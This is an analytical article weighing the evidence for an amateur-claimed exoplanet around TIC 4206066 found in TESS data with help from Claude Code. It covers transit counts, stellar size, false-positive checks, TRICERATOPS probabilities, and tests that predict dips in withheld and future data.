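| | Stronger signal | Weaker signal |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 3.18 days | 11.13 days |
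| Length of each dip | About two hours | Not reported |
| Depth | Not reported | Not reported |
| Planet's radius | Just over 1.4 times Earth's | Not reported |
| Planet's temperature | About 1,000°F | Not reported |

Wright calls the measurements "unmistakable" but does not say how deep the dips are or how large the error is. Tripp gives both for the signal at GJ 774, a depth of 365 ppm with an uncertainty of 32 ppm, which makes the depth about 11 times its error. The coverage does not include the numbers needed to calculate this ratio for TIC 4206066. Readers can still check the reported figures against one another, because a planet's period limits how long its transits can last and largely determines how hot it is.

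### Older data and a count of 23

The 3.18-day dips from Sector 98 also appear in the star's data from 2018 and 2020. Rabtsevych later used the three data sets to test whether two of them could predict the third.

Noise is much less likely to produce a match in the older data than to pass the original search, because the star and period were already fixed when the older data were checked and only the time of the first dip could vary. A 3.18-day cycle lasts 76 hours, enough for 38 separate two-hour dips. With Gaussian noise, each position has a one in 32,000 chance of reaching a signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) of 4, so the chance that any of the 38 does is about one in 840. Real noise would raise that chance, and the reports do not give the strength of the dips in either year.

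The shape of the dips is probably hard to measure from the older data. If those data come from the full-frame images, a two-hour dip has four points in 2018 and 12 in 2020, compared with 36 in Sector 98. A 30-minute image also blurs the beginning and end of a transit, so Sector 98 should give the best measurement of its length.

By Rabtsevych's account, as Darth Sahara reports it, he identified 23 dips in the three data sets. That is fewer than a planet should have produced. The expected number of transits is the number of days of data divided by the period:

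- Sector 98 has 55.94 days of data, which gives 17.6 transits.
- The reports do not name the 2018 sector. Sector 5 is a good guess, because the telescope then pointed only about six degrees away from its Sector 98 position. It ran from November 15 to December 11, 2018 and has 25.23 days of data, according to NASA's *Sector 5 Information*, which gives 7.9 transits.
- An ordinary sector in 2020 would add about eight more.

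At 3.18-day intervals, 106 days of data should contain about 33 transits, ten more than Rabtsevych counted. Lost data could explain some of the difference, but missing ten transits would mean losing about 32 days. In Sector 5, NASA excluded only about the last half day of data from one camera because of scattered light.

He may have counted only the dips that he or the software could detect individually. In the earlier example of a 200 ppm dip with 500 ppm of scatter, the transits have an average S/N of 2.4, and noise pushes about a third of them below 2, so a program that counted only dips with an S/N above 2 would report about 22 of the 33.

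Alternatively, he may have used only part of Sector 98. Half of that sector is about as long as an ordinary sector, and three ordinary sectors would contain 24 transits, almost exactly his number.

None of these explanations would count against the planet. But if the star didn't dim at some of the predicted times when TESS was collecting good data, that would be a serious problem, because a planet on a steady orbit transits every time. A list of all 33 predicted times, with the measured depth at each, would show which of these happened.

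### How large the star is

The phrase "a little smaller than our own Sun" could describe different stars, so the calculations below compare stars with 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 times the Sun's radius, each with a planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth.

The depth follows from the ratio of the two radii. For the orbit, Kepler's third law relates distance to period:

a³ = M × P²

Here a is the distance in astronomical units (AU, the distance from Earth to the Sun), M is the star's mass in Suns and P is the period in years. A period of 3.18 days is 0.00871 years. The star's mass is unknown, but for ordinary stars slightly smaller than the Sun, mass and radius are nearly the same number in solar units. This holds for two stars with known planets on IPAC's pages. One has a radius of 0.697 Suns and a mass of 0.71 Suns, calculated from the size of its planet's orbit. The other has a radius of 0.868 Suns and a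 mass, calculated the same way, of 0.88 Suns.

A transit lasts longest when the planet crosses the middle of the star. The planet travels 2πa in one period, and during the transit it covers the star's width plus its own. On a circular orbit, the longest possible transit is therefore

T = P × (R + r) / (πa)

where R is the star's radius and r the planet's. Tripp's measurements pass this check. The depth and planet size at GJ 774 imply a star about a third as wide as the Sun, for which the formula allows at most about 1.4 hours. Tripp measured 1.28.

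The planet's temperature depends on how hot the star is and how large it looks from the planet:

planet's temperature = star's temperature × √(R / 2a) × (1 − A)^¼

A is the fraction of starlight that the planet reflects, and both temperatures are in kelvins. The formula assumes that heat spreads evenly around the planet and that no atmosphere traps it. The missing stellar temperatures come from similar stars. NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4405 Overview* gives 4,361 K for a star of 0.69 solar radii, and IPAC's smaller star has almost the same temperature. A reasonable value for a star of 0.9 solar radii is 5,300 K, since IPAC's larger star has 5,298 K and NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4069 Overview* gives 5,366 K for a star of 0.93 solar radii. The Sun's temperature is about 5,770 K.

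| Star's radius (Suns) | Depth | Distance of orbit | Longest transit | Temperature if the planet reflects nothing | Temperature if it reflects 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 340 ppm | 0.038 AU | 2.1 hours | 1,170°F | 1,030°F |
| 0.9 | 200 ppm | 0.041 AU | 2.5 hours | 1,700°F | 1,520°F |
| 1.0 | 165 ppm | 0.042 AU | 2.7 hours | 1,980°F | 1,770°F |

A two-hour transit is possible for all three stars, because a planet that crosses away from the middle of the star has a shorter path, but the smallest star fits best. If "about two hours" means 1.75 to 2.25 hours, and the planet is equally likely to cross at any distance from the middle, then 59% of transits of the 0.7-Sun star would be the right length, compared with 27% for the 0.9-Sun star and 21% for a star like the Sun. That favors the smaller star by about two to one, which is weak evidence.

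The temperature is stronger evidence that the star is closer to 0.7 Suns than 0.9. A planet orbiting a star of 0.7 Suns would have the reported temperature of 1,000°F if it reflected about a third of the starlight. At 0.9 Suns, it would have to reflect almost 80%, slightly more than Venus does with its thick white clouds. Comparison with a known planet also favors 0.7 Suns. NASA's *Discovery Alert* puts HD 21749 c, which orbits a star with 70% of the Sun's mass in just under eight days, at perhaps as much as 800°F. In a 3.18-day orbit, it would be about 1,250°F, which is closer to the reported figure than the 1,700°F expected at a star of 0.9 Suns.

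Rabtsevych calculated his planet's temperature, and nobody has measured it, so the figure mainly suggests which stellar properties he or his agents used. They may have used catalog values for a small, cool star, in which case the figures fit together reasonably well, or they may have made a mistake.

The star's brightness would help settle this. If a star's distance is known, its brightness shows how much light it gives off, and a 0.9-Sun star gives off about three and a half times as much as a 0.7-Sun star. The TESS Input Catalog lists each star's brightness and usually estimates of its radius and temperature.

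The star's radius also affects the estimate of the planet's size. If Rabtsevych assumed 0.9 solar radii and the true value is 0.7, the same dips would imply a planet only 1.1 times as wide as Earth. If 1.4 Earth radii is right, a smaller star makes the signal easier to believe, because a 340 ppm dip stands out from the same noise about 1.7 times as well as a 200 ppm dip. TESS would have to observe nearly three times as many of the shallower dips to detect them equally well.

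TESS can detect dips of this size. The star TOI-4405 has a candidate planet 1.36 times as wide as Earth, which should block about 330 ppm of the star's light. The NASA Exoplanet Archive dates the candidate to 2022 and still lists it as unconfirmed.

### The 11-day signal

Rabtsevych considers the 11.13-day signal less convincing, but Wright does not say why. One reason is probably that the three data sets contain only nine or ten of its transits, compared with about 33 for the inner planet.

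Longer transits make up for part of this. A planet farther out moves more slowly, so transits at 11.13 days would last about 1.5 times as long as those at 3.18 days if both planets crossed the same part of the star. For equal depth and purely random noise, the S/N would then be about two-thirds as high, falling from 9.9 at 3.18 days to about 6.5 at 11.13 days, which is below the 7.1 that NASA's pipeline requires. To produce an equally strong signal, the outer planet would need to be about 1.7 times as wide as Earth rather than 1.4.

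With so few transits, a single fault in the data can also look like a planet. If a 1,000 ppm glitch falls in one of the five transits predicted for Sector 98 and the star does not dim during the other four, the average depth is still 200 ppm. Averaged over 17 transits, the same glitch would add only 59 ppm. Checking the five transits individually would reveal the glitch, provided that each dip is deep enough to see.

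The older data help less with this signal than with the stronger one. At least three dips are needed to show a regular repeat, and a planet with an 11.13-day period may transit only twice in an ordinary sector. The break for sending data to Earth, which lasted 1.35 days in Sector 5, could also hide a transit. Two dips separated by the interval found in Sector 98 would still be useful evidence, but much weaker than eight evenly spaced dips.

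If both planets exist, the outer one would be about 2.3 times as far from the star as the inner one. At that distance, its temperature would be about 500°F, based on the 1,000°F that Rabtsevych gives for the inner planet.

The two orbits fit together slightly better around a smaller star. At 0.9 Suns, a two-hour transit puts the inner planet's path 62% of the way from the star's center to its edge. The outer planet, 2.3 times as far out, would miss the star if it orbited in exactly the same plane. At 0.7 Suns, the inner planet's path would be only 37% of the way out, and an outer planet in the same plane would still transit near the edge. The difference matters little, because a tilt of just over one degree between the orbits would let both planets transit the larger star.

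The ratio of the two periods, 11.13 to 3.18, is 3.50, so two of the longer periods last as long as seven of the shorter ones. Because the published periods are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 3.493 to 3.507. Two unrelated periods would have a ratio that close to a multiple of 0.5 only about 3% of the time.

The ratio of the two periods could be a coincidence, or two real planets could have orbits in that ratio. The weaker signal could also be partly an echo of the stronger one. If the ratio is exactly 3.5, every second 11.13-day dip falls at the same point in the 3.18-day cycle. If the inner planet transits at that point, half of the dips attributed to the outer planet would be transits of the inner one. An echo is not the most natural explanation, because echoes at two or three times the shorter period should be stronger and appear higher on the program's list. Rabtsevych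 could test for an echo by deleting the data inside the 3.18-day dips and searching again, as the exoVetter search did for its stars. The press reports do not say whether his agents took this step.

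## Checking whether something other than a planet causes the dips

A strong, regular dip can still come from a pair of eclipsing stars. According to Wright, Rabtsevych used Claude Code to run 74 tests to try to disprove the planet. Wright describes only one, in which the agent used each pair of the three data sets to predict the dips in the third and was right all three times. PCWPlus also mentions only that test, so the other 73 have no published description or result.

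It is also unclear what Rabtsevych counted as a test. The 74 tests could be different checks, or a dozen checks that the agent repeated with different settings. He may well have run the standard checks on the light curve, because they are easy to run. According to Cowing, the free exoVetter package covers several checks on the light curve and one on the position of the dimming.

These are the main checks that astronomers use:

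| Check | What it can expose | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Odd against even transits | A binary with twice the reported period | TESS light curve |
| Secondary eclipse | A companion that gives off its own light | TESS light curve |
| Independent reductions | Errors made in producing the light curve | TESS images, or light curves from several teams |
| Position of the dimming | Eclipses of another star, usually a pixel or more away | TESS images |
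| Neighbors in Gaia data | Stars close enough to contaminate the measurement | Public star catalog |
| High-resolution imaging | Companions within about an arcsecond | New images |
| Transits in several colors | Blends of stars with different colors | New ground-based light curves |
| Radial velocities | A star or brown dwarf orbiting the target | New spectra |

An agent can run the first five using public data. It cannot make the observations for the last three, but it can search archives for existing images and spectra.

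Vora (2026), in *A 36.34-day Sub-Neptune Candidate Transiting the Nearby K Dwarf TIC 402710280*, reports most of these checks for one star. Vora, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, also used Claude to write the analysis code, so the paper is a good guide to what an outsider with similar tools can document.

### Checks on the light curve

An eclipsing binary can look like a planet with half the binary's orbital period. If two stars orbit each other every 6.36 days, each passes in front of the other once per orbit. On a circular orbit, the eclipses come 3.18 days apart, and a search program may report that as the period. Unless the stars are equally hot, deeper and shallower eclipses alternate, so astronomers compare the average depth of the odd-numbered dips with that of the even-numbered ones. For a weaker, 3.78-day signal at the same star, Vora measured 382 ± 39 ppm for the odd dips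 and 437 ± 46 ppm for the even ones. The difference of 55 ppm is less than its uncertainty of 60 ppm, so the signal passes this test.

The check is less useful for very shallow dips. In the earlier example of a 200 ppm dip with 500 ppm of scatter, the Sector 98 data would give the average depth to within about 20 ppm and the odd-even difference to within about 40 ppm. The difference would have to be at least about 120 ppm, as with alternating dips of 260 and 140 ppm, to clearly exceed the noise. Two nearly identical stars would pass the check however good the data were.

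A secondary eclipse is a second, usually shallower dip that occurs when the star blocks the light from the object orbiting it. On a circular orbit, it comes halfway between transits. A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth in a 3.18-day orbit would reflect at most about 3 ppm of its star's light, far too little for TESS to detect. A visible secondary eclipse at TIC 4206066 would therefore rule out a planet of that size.

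Vora found no dip halfway through the orbit, where the measured depth was −39 ± 39 ppm. A secondary eclipse can come earlier or later if the orbit is elongated, so Vora also searched from 30% to 70% of the way through. The strongest dip there was 204 ± 53 ppm, but most of it came from half a day of data in one sector, and it did not recur in two others. These limits exclude a companion whose surface is about as bright as the star's, but not every binary, because light from the target dilutes both eclipses of a background pair equally. If the secondary eclipse is a fifth as deep as the primary, a 200 ppm signal has a secondary of only 40 ppm, which could easily go unnoticed.

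Comparing reductions, which are light curves that different teams or programs made from the same images, can reveal processing errors. Vora's four transits come from three reductions and have consistent depths, averaging 2,092 ppm. But when Vora compared two of the transits with the Quick-Look Pipeline's version, one was shallower by 3.1 times the combined uncertainty, for reasons Vora could not identify. The comparison also showed that the pipeline's time stamps were off by about two minutes at both transits, which hardly matters for a two-hour dip. Vora reported the timing error to the team that runs the pipeline.

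### Which star is dimming

To locate the source of a dip, a program averages the images taken during transits and subtracts the result from the average of the images taken outside transits. This leaves only the missing light, which should be centered on the target star if that star is the source. For Vora's main candidate, the center lies 1.5 ± 1.3 arcseconds from the target. Vora also tested the method on 40 confirmed planets. The method placed 30 signals on the correct star and none on a neighboring star, and the other ten results were unclear.

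Pagés Navarrete used a similar method on 145 TESS signals that astronomers had already rejected. In 61 of them (42%), the dimming came from a point more than one pixel from the target star. The true share caused by neighboring stars is probably higher, since this test misses closer neighbors. One candidate passed the test even though a star 2.2 arcseconds from the target, about a tenth of a pixel, was bright enough to cause the whole signal.

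The precision also depends on the dip's depth. Vora's 3.78-day signal has a depth of 407 ppm, and its center is uncertain by 6.7 arcseconds. The dips at TIC 4206066 are probably shallower, so unless the star is bright or the extra transits improve the precision a lot, the TESS images may not distinguish the star from a neighbor 10 or 15 arcseconds away.

The next step is to list the neighboring stars using the catalog from Gaia, a European space telescope, which gives the positions and brightnesses of more than a billion stars. A neighbor can cause the signal only if it supplies at least as much light as the dip removes. For a 200 ppm dip, a star 5,000 times fainter than the target is bright enough if an eclipse hides it completely. For Vora's 2,092 ppm candidate, the neighbor can be at most about 480 times fainter.

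A background star is therefore harder to rule out as the cause of a shallow dip. Vora's target has one 3.5 arcseconds away that is about 350 times fainter. That star would have to dim by 74% to produce the main signal, and Vora found that no eclipse by a pair of ordinary stars fits the transits nearly as well as a planet does. It would have to dim by only 14% to produce the 407 ppm signal. For a 200 ppm signal, 7% would be enough, and many binaries have eclipses that deep.

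Gaia can also reveal companions too close to appear as separate stars. Its catalog lists a value called RUWE, which is near 1 when a single star's motion fits the measurements well. A RUWE above 1.4 suggests a hidden companion. Vora's star has a RUWE of 1.00. Pagés Navarrete describes a candidate that had passed the position test and had two consistent detections from the ground, but its RUWE was 2.81. No other check on that candidate suggested a companion.

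Photographs from the 1950s may also show what now lies directly behind the star, because stars 116 light-years away often move about ten arcseconds across the sky in 70 years. Tripp used archival plates and Gaia's velocity measurements to rule out some of the binary explanations for GJ 774. Rabtsevych or his agents could have looked up TIC 4206066 in Gaia and in digitized photographs within an hour. It is unclear from the press reports whether they did.

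### Checks that need another telescope

A candidate can pass the TESS checks and still not be a planet. Pagés Navarrete started with 435 unresolved candidates, which a neural network and the position test reduced to 20, and only one of those qualified as a validated planet. Of the other 19, position or contamination by a neighbor ruled out seven, color ruled out four, and models of the system favored a binary for two. For three more, ground-based observers either failed to detect the signal or could not rule out neighboring stars as its source. Gaia's figure counted against one, and the last two lacked the necessary images. All 19 had looked like planets in their folded light curves, so a convincing light curve is not enough to establish that a candidate is a planet. The proportion does not carry over to TIC 4206066, because these candidates had periods below 1.5 days and many had much deeper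 dips.

Comparing the depth of the dips in different colors helps distinguish a planet from an eclipsing binary, because a planet is dark and blocks nearly the same fraction of light at every wavelength. If a red binary lies next to a bluer target, its eclipses look deeper in red light. One of Pagés Navarrete's rejected candidates had a depth of 0.57% in blue-green light and 1.49% in the near infrared. TESS measures brightness in a single broad band, so its data cannot show such a difference. Earth's atmosphere also makes dips of a few hundred ppm very hard to see, so ground-based observers would do better to look for deep eclipses in the neighbors of TIC 4206066.

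High-resolution imaging can reveal stars within about one arcsecond of the target. In speckle imaging, a telescope takes thousands of very short exposures to reduce atmospheric blurring, and software combines them. The result includes a contrast curve, which gives the faintest companion detectable at each distance from the star. Even if the planet were real, light from a hidden companion would make it seem smaller than it is. If TIC 4206066 had a companion of equal brightness, half the measured light would come from the companion, so the true dip would be twice as deep as the measured one and the planet would be about 2.0 times as wide as Earth instead of 1.4.

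Radial velocity measurements can show whether the orbiting object is too heavy to be a planet. If the planet at TIC 4206066 is rocky and has about three times Earth's mass, it would move its star back and forth at about 1.5 meters per second, which only the best spectrographs can measure. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass in the same orbit would move the target star at about 17 kilometers per second, so a few ordinary spectra could rule one out. They might not reveal a background binary, because its motion would not affect the target star.

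### How TRICERATOPS calculates a probability

TRICERATOPS compares possible explanations for a dip, such as a planet orbiting the target or a binary in the background. It first estimates how much light each nearby star contributes to the TESS measurement. Then, for each explanation, it generates many random systems and compares their light curves with the data. *NEMESIS* (2026), a search for planets around red dwarfs, used the program to fit 15 explanations, with five million random samples in each of 20 runs.

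An explanation scores well if it fits the data without needing unusual properties. The program multiplies that score by the explanation's prior probability, an estimate of how common such systems are before anyone looks at the light curve. *VaTEST II* (2023) describes these two ingredients, and by Bayes' rule the probability of explanation j is

P(j) = prior(j) × fit(j) / sum of prior × fit over all explanations

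These values give the false positive probability (FPP) defined earlier. The nearby false positive probability (NFPP) is the total probability of the explanations in which a known neighbor has a planet orbiting it, is an eclipsing binary, or is an eclipsing binary with twice the reported period.

The usual limits for a validated planet, 0.015 for the FPP and 0.001 for the NFPP, come from *Vetting of 384 TESS Objects of Interest with TRICERATOPS* (2020). An FPP below 0.015 rounds to 1% or less, and the NFPP limit is based on where confirmed planets clustered in the results. *Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* (2023) calls candidates marginal validations if they meet the same NFPP limit and have an FPP between 0.015 and 0.5. An NFPP of 0.1 or more indicates a likely false positive from a nearby star, according to *A systematic validation of hot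 Neptunes in TESS data* (2022).

These probabilities depend on the priors. *A systematic validation of hot Neptunes* points out that the program treats a planet's size and period as unrelated, although some sizes are rare at short periods. The probabilities also depend on the information the program has about hidden companions. *NEMESIS* gives one candidate, TOI-1235.01, an FPP of 0.030, nearly all of it from the possibility that a planet orbits an unseen companion of the target. Without images, the program can estimate that risk only from how common companions are in general.

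Pagés Navarrete needed an image to validate TOI-6662 b, a planet about the size of Earth that orbits a red dwarf every seven hours. From the light curve and the known neighbors alone, its FPP was 0.061, four times the limit. With a contrast curve from the Gemini telescope image added, the FPP fell to 0.0035 and the NFPP was 0.0005, so the planet met both limits. The FPP fell because the image ruled out most of the hidden companions that could have explained the dips.

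Vora's main candidate meets the limits without an image. Over ten runs, its FPP averaged 0.003 and ranged from 0.000 to 0.012, and its NFPP was below one in a million. Vora still calls it a candidate because no one has taken high-resolution images of the star and the calculation relies on averages for unseen companions.

*Validation and Physical Characterization of Seven TESS Exoplanets* (2026) is less strict. It validates planets without images and calls this the conservative choice, because imaging generally lowers the FPP. That argument is reasonable for candidates as a group, but an image of a single star may reveal a companion, which can change both the FPP and the planet's estimated size. Vora's caution seems justified, especially for a first claim about a star that nobody else has studied. Without images, the same program can also overestimate the FPP. *Two Validated Planets and 179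 Candidates* (2026) keeps some signals on its list despite an FPP of 0.90 or more, partly because the calculation did not include images or ground-based light curves.

None of the press reports gives an FPP for TIC 4206066. An agent could have calculated one with TRICERATOPS, and this may have been one of the 73 undescribed tests. Even if the FPP were very low, Rabtsevych would still need high-resolution images of the star, as Vora does now, unless someone has already taken them.

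### How much 74 tests can prove

A test supports the planet only if a false positive would be more likely than a planet to fail it. A background eclipsing binary repeats as reliably as a planet, so its dips would also appear on schedule in 2018, 2020 and 2025, remain after different ways of flattening the light curve, and show up with any search algorithm. Fifty such tests could make a convincing case that the dips are real but would give no information about which star causes them.

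Vora's 3.78-day signal is a good example, and its period and depth are fairly close to those expected at TIC 4206066. It appears separately in older and newer data, and its period stays constant over 650 orbits. Its depth is consistent across eight sectors, its odd and even dips match, and it has no secondary eclipse. Vora still declines to call it a planet candidate because the target and the background star are not separable in the TESS images and the NFPP is 0.015, which is 15 times the limit.

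The tests also overlap because one agent ran them on data from one telescope. If it misread the time stamps or used the wrong radius for the star, every test that relied on that value would inherit the error. A formula for averaging measurements gives a rough idea of the cost. When n equally noisy measurements have a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is as precise as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

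independent measurements. With 74 measurements and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two. With a correlation of 0.1 it is about nine. Tests of a planet are not repeated measurements of one quantity, and nobody outside the project knows how closely these were related, but the formula shows how quickly a large count can shrink.

Software developers have a similar problem. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists 154 tests that Claude wrote for a social app, covering features from logging in to a tournament bracket. As the title indicates, the tests still missed something important.

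Checking answers against other models may catch a bug in one program, but it cannot correct a flaw in the TESS data that all the models use. Even specialist programs test different explanations for the dips. *Vetting of 384 TESS Objects of Interest* compares TRICERATOPS with an older program, VESPA, and finds that several candidates qualify as planets with VESPA but not with TRICERATOPS, mainly because TRICERATOPS includes the possibility of a planet orbiting an unseen companion star. Two programs that both omitted this possibility could give the same result and both overstate its certainty.

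Agreement between separate teams also has limits as evidence. Collier and colleagues also validated TOI-6662 b, but they used the same TESS photometry, the same program and a contrast curve from the same instrument. Pagés Navarrete therefore concludes that the result is reproducible, but does not count the match as a second body of evidence. Outside reviewers can still notice things the original researcher missed. Vora thanks two people for independent checks, one of which prompted the comparison that exposed the pipeline's time-stamp error.

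Even if the tests overlapped, a failed one would have been informative. A clear secondary eclipse would have ended the case for the planet, and so would a dip centered on another star. Rabtsevych risked disproving his own idea by looking for such failures, which is better than collecting only supporting evidence. How strongly the passed tests support the planet depends on how easily each could have failed.

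The number of failures would help to show this. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a real planet, a real planet should fail about four of 74 independent tests, and would pass them all only 2% of the time. If failing a test requires a discrepancy of more than three times the uncertainty, a real planet would pass them all 82% of the time. Wright reports neither the standard nor the number of failures. Other researchers do report awkward results: Tripp found that 40% of the missing light in the 2026 data appeared at the position of the wrong star, and Vora's transits arrive early or late by about 22 minutes on average, for unknown reasons.

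Vora also states in advance which observations would overturn the claim: an image showing a bright companion, a 74% eclipse of the neighboring star during a transit, or a velocity change far above a few meters per second. All three require telescopes other than TESS. Rabtsevych has publicly named one result that would count against his planet, which is the star not dimming on time in November. That test can't rule out a background binary, because a binary would also produce dips on time.

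## Predicting dips in withheld and future data

A planet on a steady orbit transits at regular intervals, so anyone who knows its period precisely can predict its transits years ahead. To test his planet, Rabtsevych first asked Claude Code to predict dips in old data that he had withheld from it, and then published predicted times for dips that TESS had not yet observed.

Wright reports that in the first test, the agent correctly predicted the dips in each of the three data sets from the other two. Darth Sahara and PCWPlus also report that Rabtsevych hid part of the data. None of them gives the predicted times, the measured times or how close a prediction had to be to count as correct, so the difficulty of the test has to be estimated using assumed errors.

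### How timing errors grow

The transits of a planet on a steady orbit follow a straight line:

T(n) = T₀ + n × P

T₀ is the time of one transit, P is the period and n is the number of orbits since T₀. An error in T₀ shifts every prediction by the same amount, while an error in P accumulates with each orbit, so after 500 orbits it shifts the prediction by 500 times the error in P.

Suppose that each transit time has an independent error σ of 0.01 day, or 14.4 minutes. For N transits in a row, the error in the period is

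σ_P = σ × √(12 / [N(N² − 1)])

For the 17 transits in Sector 98, this gives a period error of 43 seconds. If the older data come from late November of 2018 and 2020, the 2020 transits happened about 577 orbits earlier and the 2018 transits about 807 orbits earlier. The error would then grow to 6.9 hours for 2020 and 9.6 hours for 2018. The dips last only two hours, so the Sector 98 data alone were not enough to predict exactly when the star dimmed in either year. For an ordinary sector with eight transits, the period error is 2.2 minutes, which grows to about 30 hours over 807 orbits.

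Combining the 2018 and 2020 sectors gives the period about 70 times more precisely than either sector alone. Averaging eight transits gives the timing of each group to within five minutes, so the interval between the two groups has an error of about seven minutes. That interval spans 230 orbits, so the error in the period is less than two seconds.

This works only if the agent counts the orbits correctly. The spacing of the dips within the two older sectors gives a rough period that predicts the interval between the groups to within about six hours. Miscounting by one orbit would change that interval by 76 hours, so only one count fits.

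To predict the 2025 dips, the agent then extends the line:

T(2025) = T(2020) + (577 / 230) × [T(2020) − T(2018)]

Every minute of error in the two-year interval becomes 2.5 minutes in the prediction. The other two arrangements are easier, because the missing data lie closer to the known data or between them:

| Data withheld | Data supplied | Expected error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2018 and 2020 | 22 minutes |
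| 2018 | 2020 and 2025 | 7 minutes |
| 2020 | 2018 and 2025 | 4 minutes |

All three errors are small compared with a two-hour dip, so a real planet should pass easily. The assumed 0.01 day may be optimistic for dips too shallow to see individually. At 0.02 day, the errors in the table double and still fit within the dip, but the orbit count becomes less certain. With the 2020 data withheld, the agent would then have about a 4% chance of counting the wrong number of orbits between 2018 and 2025. Miscounting by one orbit would move the 2020 prediction by almost 22 hours, so a correct prediction would also show that the count was right.

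Once the agent has measured the transit times, a spreadsheet could calculate when other dips should occur. A correct prediction is therefore evidence that the star dims regularly, but it is little evidence of how capable Claude is.

### Why three correct predictions count as about one

All three arrangements test whether the same three points lie on one straight line. With the orbit counts used here, a 60-minute error in the 2025 prediction corresponds to a 24-minute error for 2018 and a 17-minute error for 2020. An agent that predicts the 2025 dips to within an hour will therefore also get the other two right.

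This greatly changes the odds of succeeding by luck. If the 2025 dips were unrelated to the earlier ones, a prediction would land within an hour of a dip about once in 38 tries, because the cycle lasts 76 hours. If the three reported successes were independent, the odds of getting them all by luck would be about one in 55,000. The actual odds are much closer to one in 38.

Even those odds assume that Rabtsevych tested only one star. If he had compared 38 unrelated signals with older data and kept the best match, he could expect about one to pass by luck. According to Wright, Rabtsevych settled on TIC 4206066 before he looked at the older data, which would avoid this problem, but Wright does not say whether Rabtsevych had already tried the same comparison on other stars.

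### How much the agent and its user already knew

Rabtsevych picked this star out of 126,000 because it dimmed every 3.18 days in Sector 98, so he already knew that the sector contained dips when he later withheld it from Claude Code. The agent could still get their timing wrong, but there was no chance that the dips would be missing.

If Wright has the order of events right, the 2018 and 2020 data are a fairer test because they played no part in choosing the star. But Rabtsevych had also looked at them before he ran the 74 tests, and had seen dips at the same interval. Any surprise therefore came when he first opened the older data, and the later test with Claude Code mainly added a check on the exact timing.

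A coding agent can also get information from a withheld file indirectly. Claude Code can read other files in its working folder, where an earlier step may have saved a period calculated from all three data sets. Rabtsevych could also have included such a period in his prompt. The rounded value of 3.18 days would be too imprecise to help much, but a period accurate to 0.00001 day would be enough to predict dips 577 orbits away to within about eight minutes. The safest arrangement would be a new session in a folder containing only the two permitted light curves. The press reports do not describe his setup.

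### A better-documented test at GJ 774

Tripp ran a similar test on the candidate at GJ 774 and reports it in enough detail for readers to judge the result. The candidate came from a list of 38,746 signals flagged by NASA's SPOC software. Automated cuts reduced the list to 379 signals. Tripp then examined the light curves of five red dwarfs from the shortened list and pursued the strongest signal. Data from 2025 helped push that signal over SPOC's threshold, so Tripp treats only the four sectors from 2026 as independent.

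Tripp predicted the 2026 transits by fitting a straight line to the transit times from 2019, 2020 and 2023. The predictions were uncertain by 15 minutes, and the transit lasts 77 minutes. At the predicted times, the star was dimmer by an average of 304 ± 43 ppm.

Tripp then measured how often noise could produce an average dip as deep as the real one. In each trial, Tripp shifted the four sectors by random amounts, so that the predicted times fell on ordinary starlight, and measured the average depth again. The deepest false dip in 100,000 trials was 264 ppm. The chance that noise would match the real result is therefore below three in 100,000, at 95% confidence. Even if Tripp had tested all 379 signals this way, noise would have produced a match only about 1% of the time.

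Knowing when to look for dips made the test much more sensitive. LEO-vetter, an automated vetting program, did not detect the signal in the 2026 data alone. The signal's detection score was 4.1, below the usual cutoff of 7.1.

The result depends somewhat on the processing. In a second light curve that Tripp made from the same images, the dip was 213 ± 45 ppm, and 14 of the 100,000 shifted versions had dips at least as deep. Tripp also discloses that this was not a strict prediction test, because the method of weighting the sectors changed during revision and the assumed transit shape came from a fit that included the 2026 data. Tripp left out one transit affected by scattered light after looking at it, but including it would have deepened the average dip to 342 ppm.

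The press reports mention no comparison with shifted data for TIC 4206066. Rabtsevych or his agents could easily run one on the 2018 and 2020 data to measure how often the noise in those years produces an equally deep dip at the predicted times.

Tripp's test used 2026 data that TESS had already collected when SPOC released the signal that June, so readers have to trust Tripp's statement that those data did not influence the choice. Rabtsevych's forecast avoids this weakness because he published it before the observations began.

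### What MIT's approval means

Wright writes that Rabtsevych asked for TESS to be pointed at his star. TESS was probably going to observe that part of the sky anyway. MIT's *Observation Sector 110* dates the run October 31 to November 26, 2026, and lists it as the twelfth of sixteen consecutive sectors covering southern mid-latitudes. Rabtsevych's request changed how often the spacecraft would save measurements of the star, from every 200 seconds in the full-frame images to every two minutes.

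The telescope collects about the same total light at either rate, so two-minute data would barely improve the precision of the average depth. The main benefits are a sharper view of each dip's beginning and end, and processing by SPOC, which also searches the combined two-minute data from several sectors for planets.

MIT reserves up to 500 places per sector, for stars recorded at two-minute intervals, for requests outside its regular guest program. It calls these Director's Discretionary Targets. The operations team, the head of the TESS science team and an expert chosen by the head review each request and check that the star will fall on one of the detectors. MIT's rules set no minimum strength of evidence for a planet candidate.

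Requests should normally arrive six weeks before a sector starts, which made September 19 the deadline for Sector 110. In some circumstances, MIT may accept them up to two weeks before the start. By his account, the search and tests took about two weeks in September, so he either finished in time for the September 19 deadline or used the later one.

MIT lists his request as program 100, under the name Pavel Rabtsevich, and marks it as active. Its title describes the star as a nearby K dwarf, an orange star smaller and cooler than the Sun. Six of the next seven programs, including one from Vora, also name planet candidates in their titles. Other programs on the list are unrelated to planets, such as a request to observe the X-ray source Cygnus X-1.

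Approval seems to be common. MIT says its reviewers assign a number to each proposal, and 106 of the numbers from 1 to 107 appear on its public list. Unless the reviewers number only the proposals they accept, they have rejected very few. Approval means they considered the star worth one of 500 places, not that they thought the planet was real, so it is modest evidence that the request was sensible.

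Approval also does not put the candidate on an official list. According to Tripp, since August 19, 2026, ExoFOP has accepted candidates from outsiders only after publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so Rabtsevych would need such a paper to register his candidate there.

### What the forecast can test

Rabtsevych uploaded the predicted times to Zenodo about three weeks before the run began. This is a stronger test than withholding old data because neither he nor his agents could have seen the new measurements.

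The older data make the forecast much more precise. The middle of the November run comes about 107 orbits after the middle of Sector 98. With the assumed error of 0.01 day per transit, a forecast from Sector 98 alone would time the new transits to within 76 minutes, while one from all three data sets would time them to within about four minutes.

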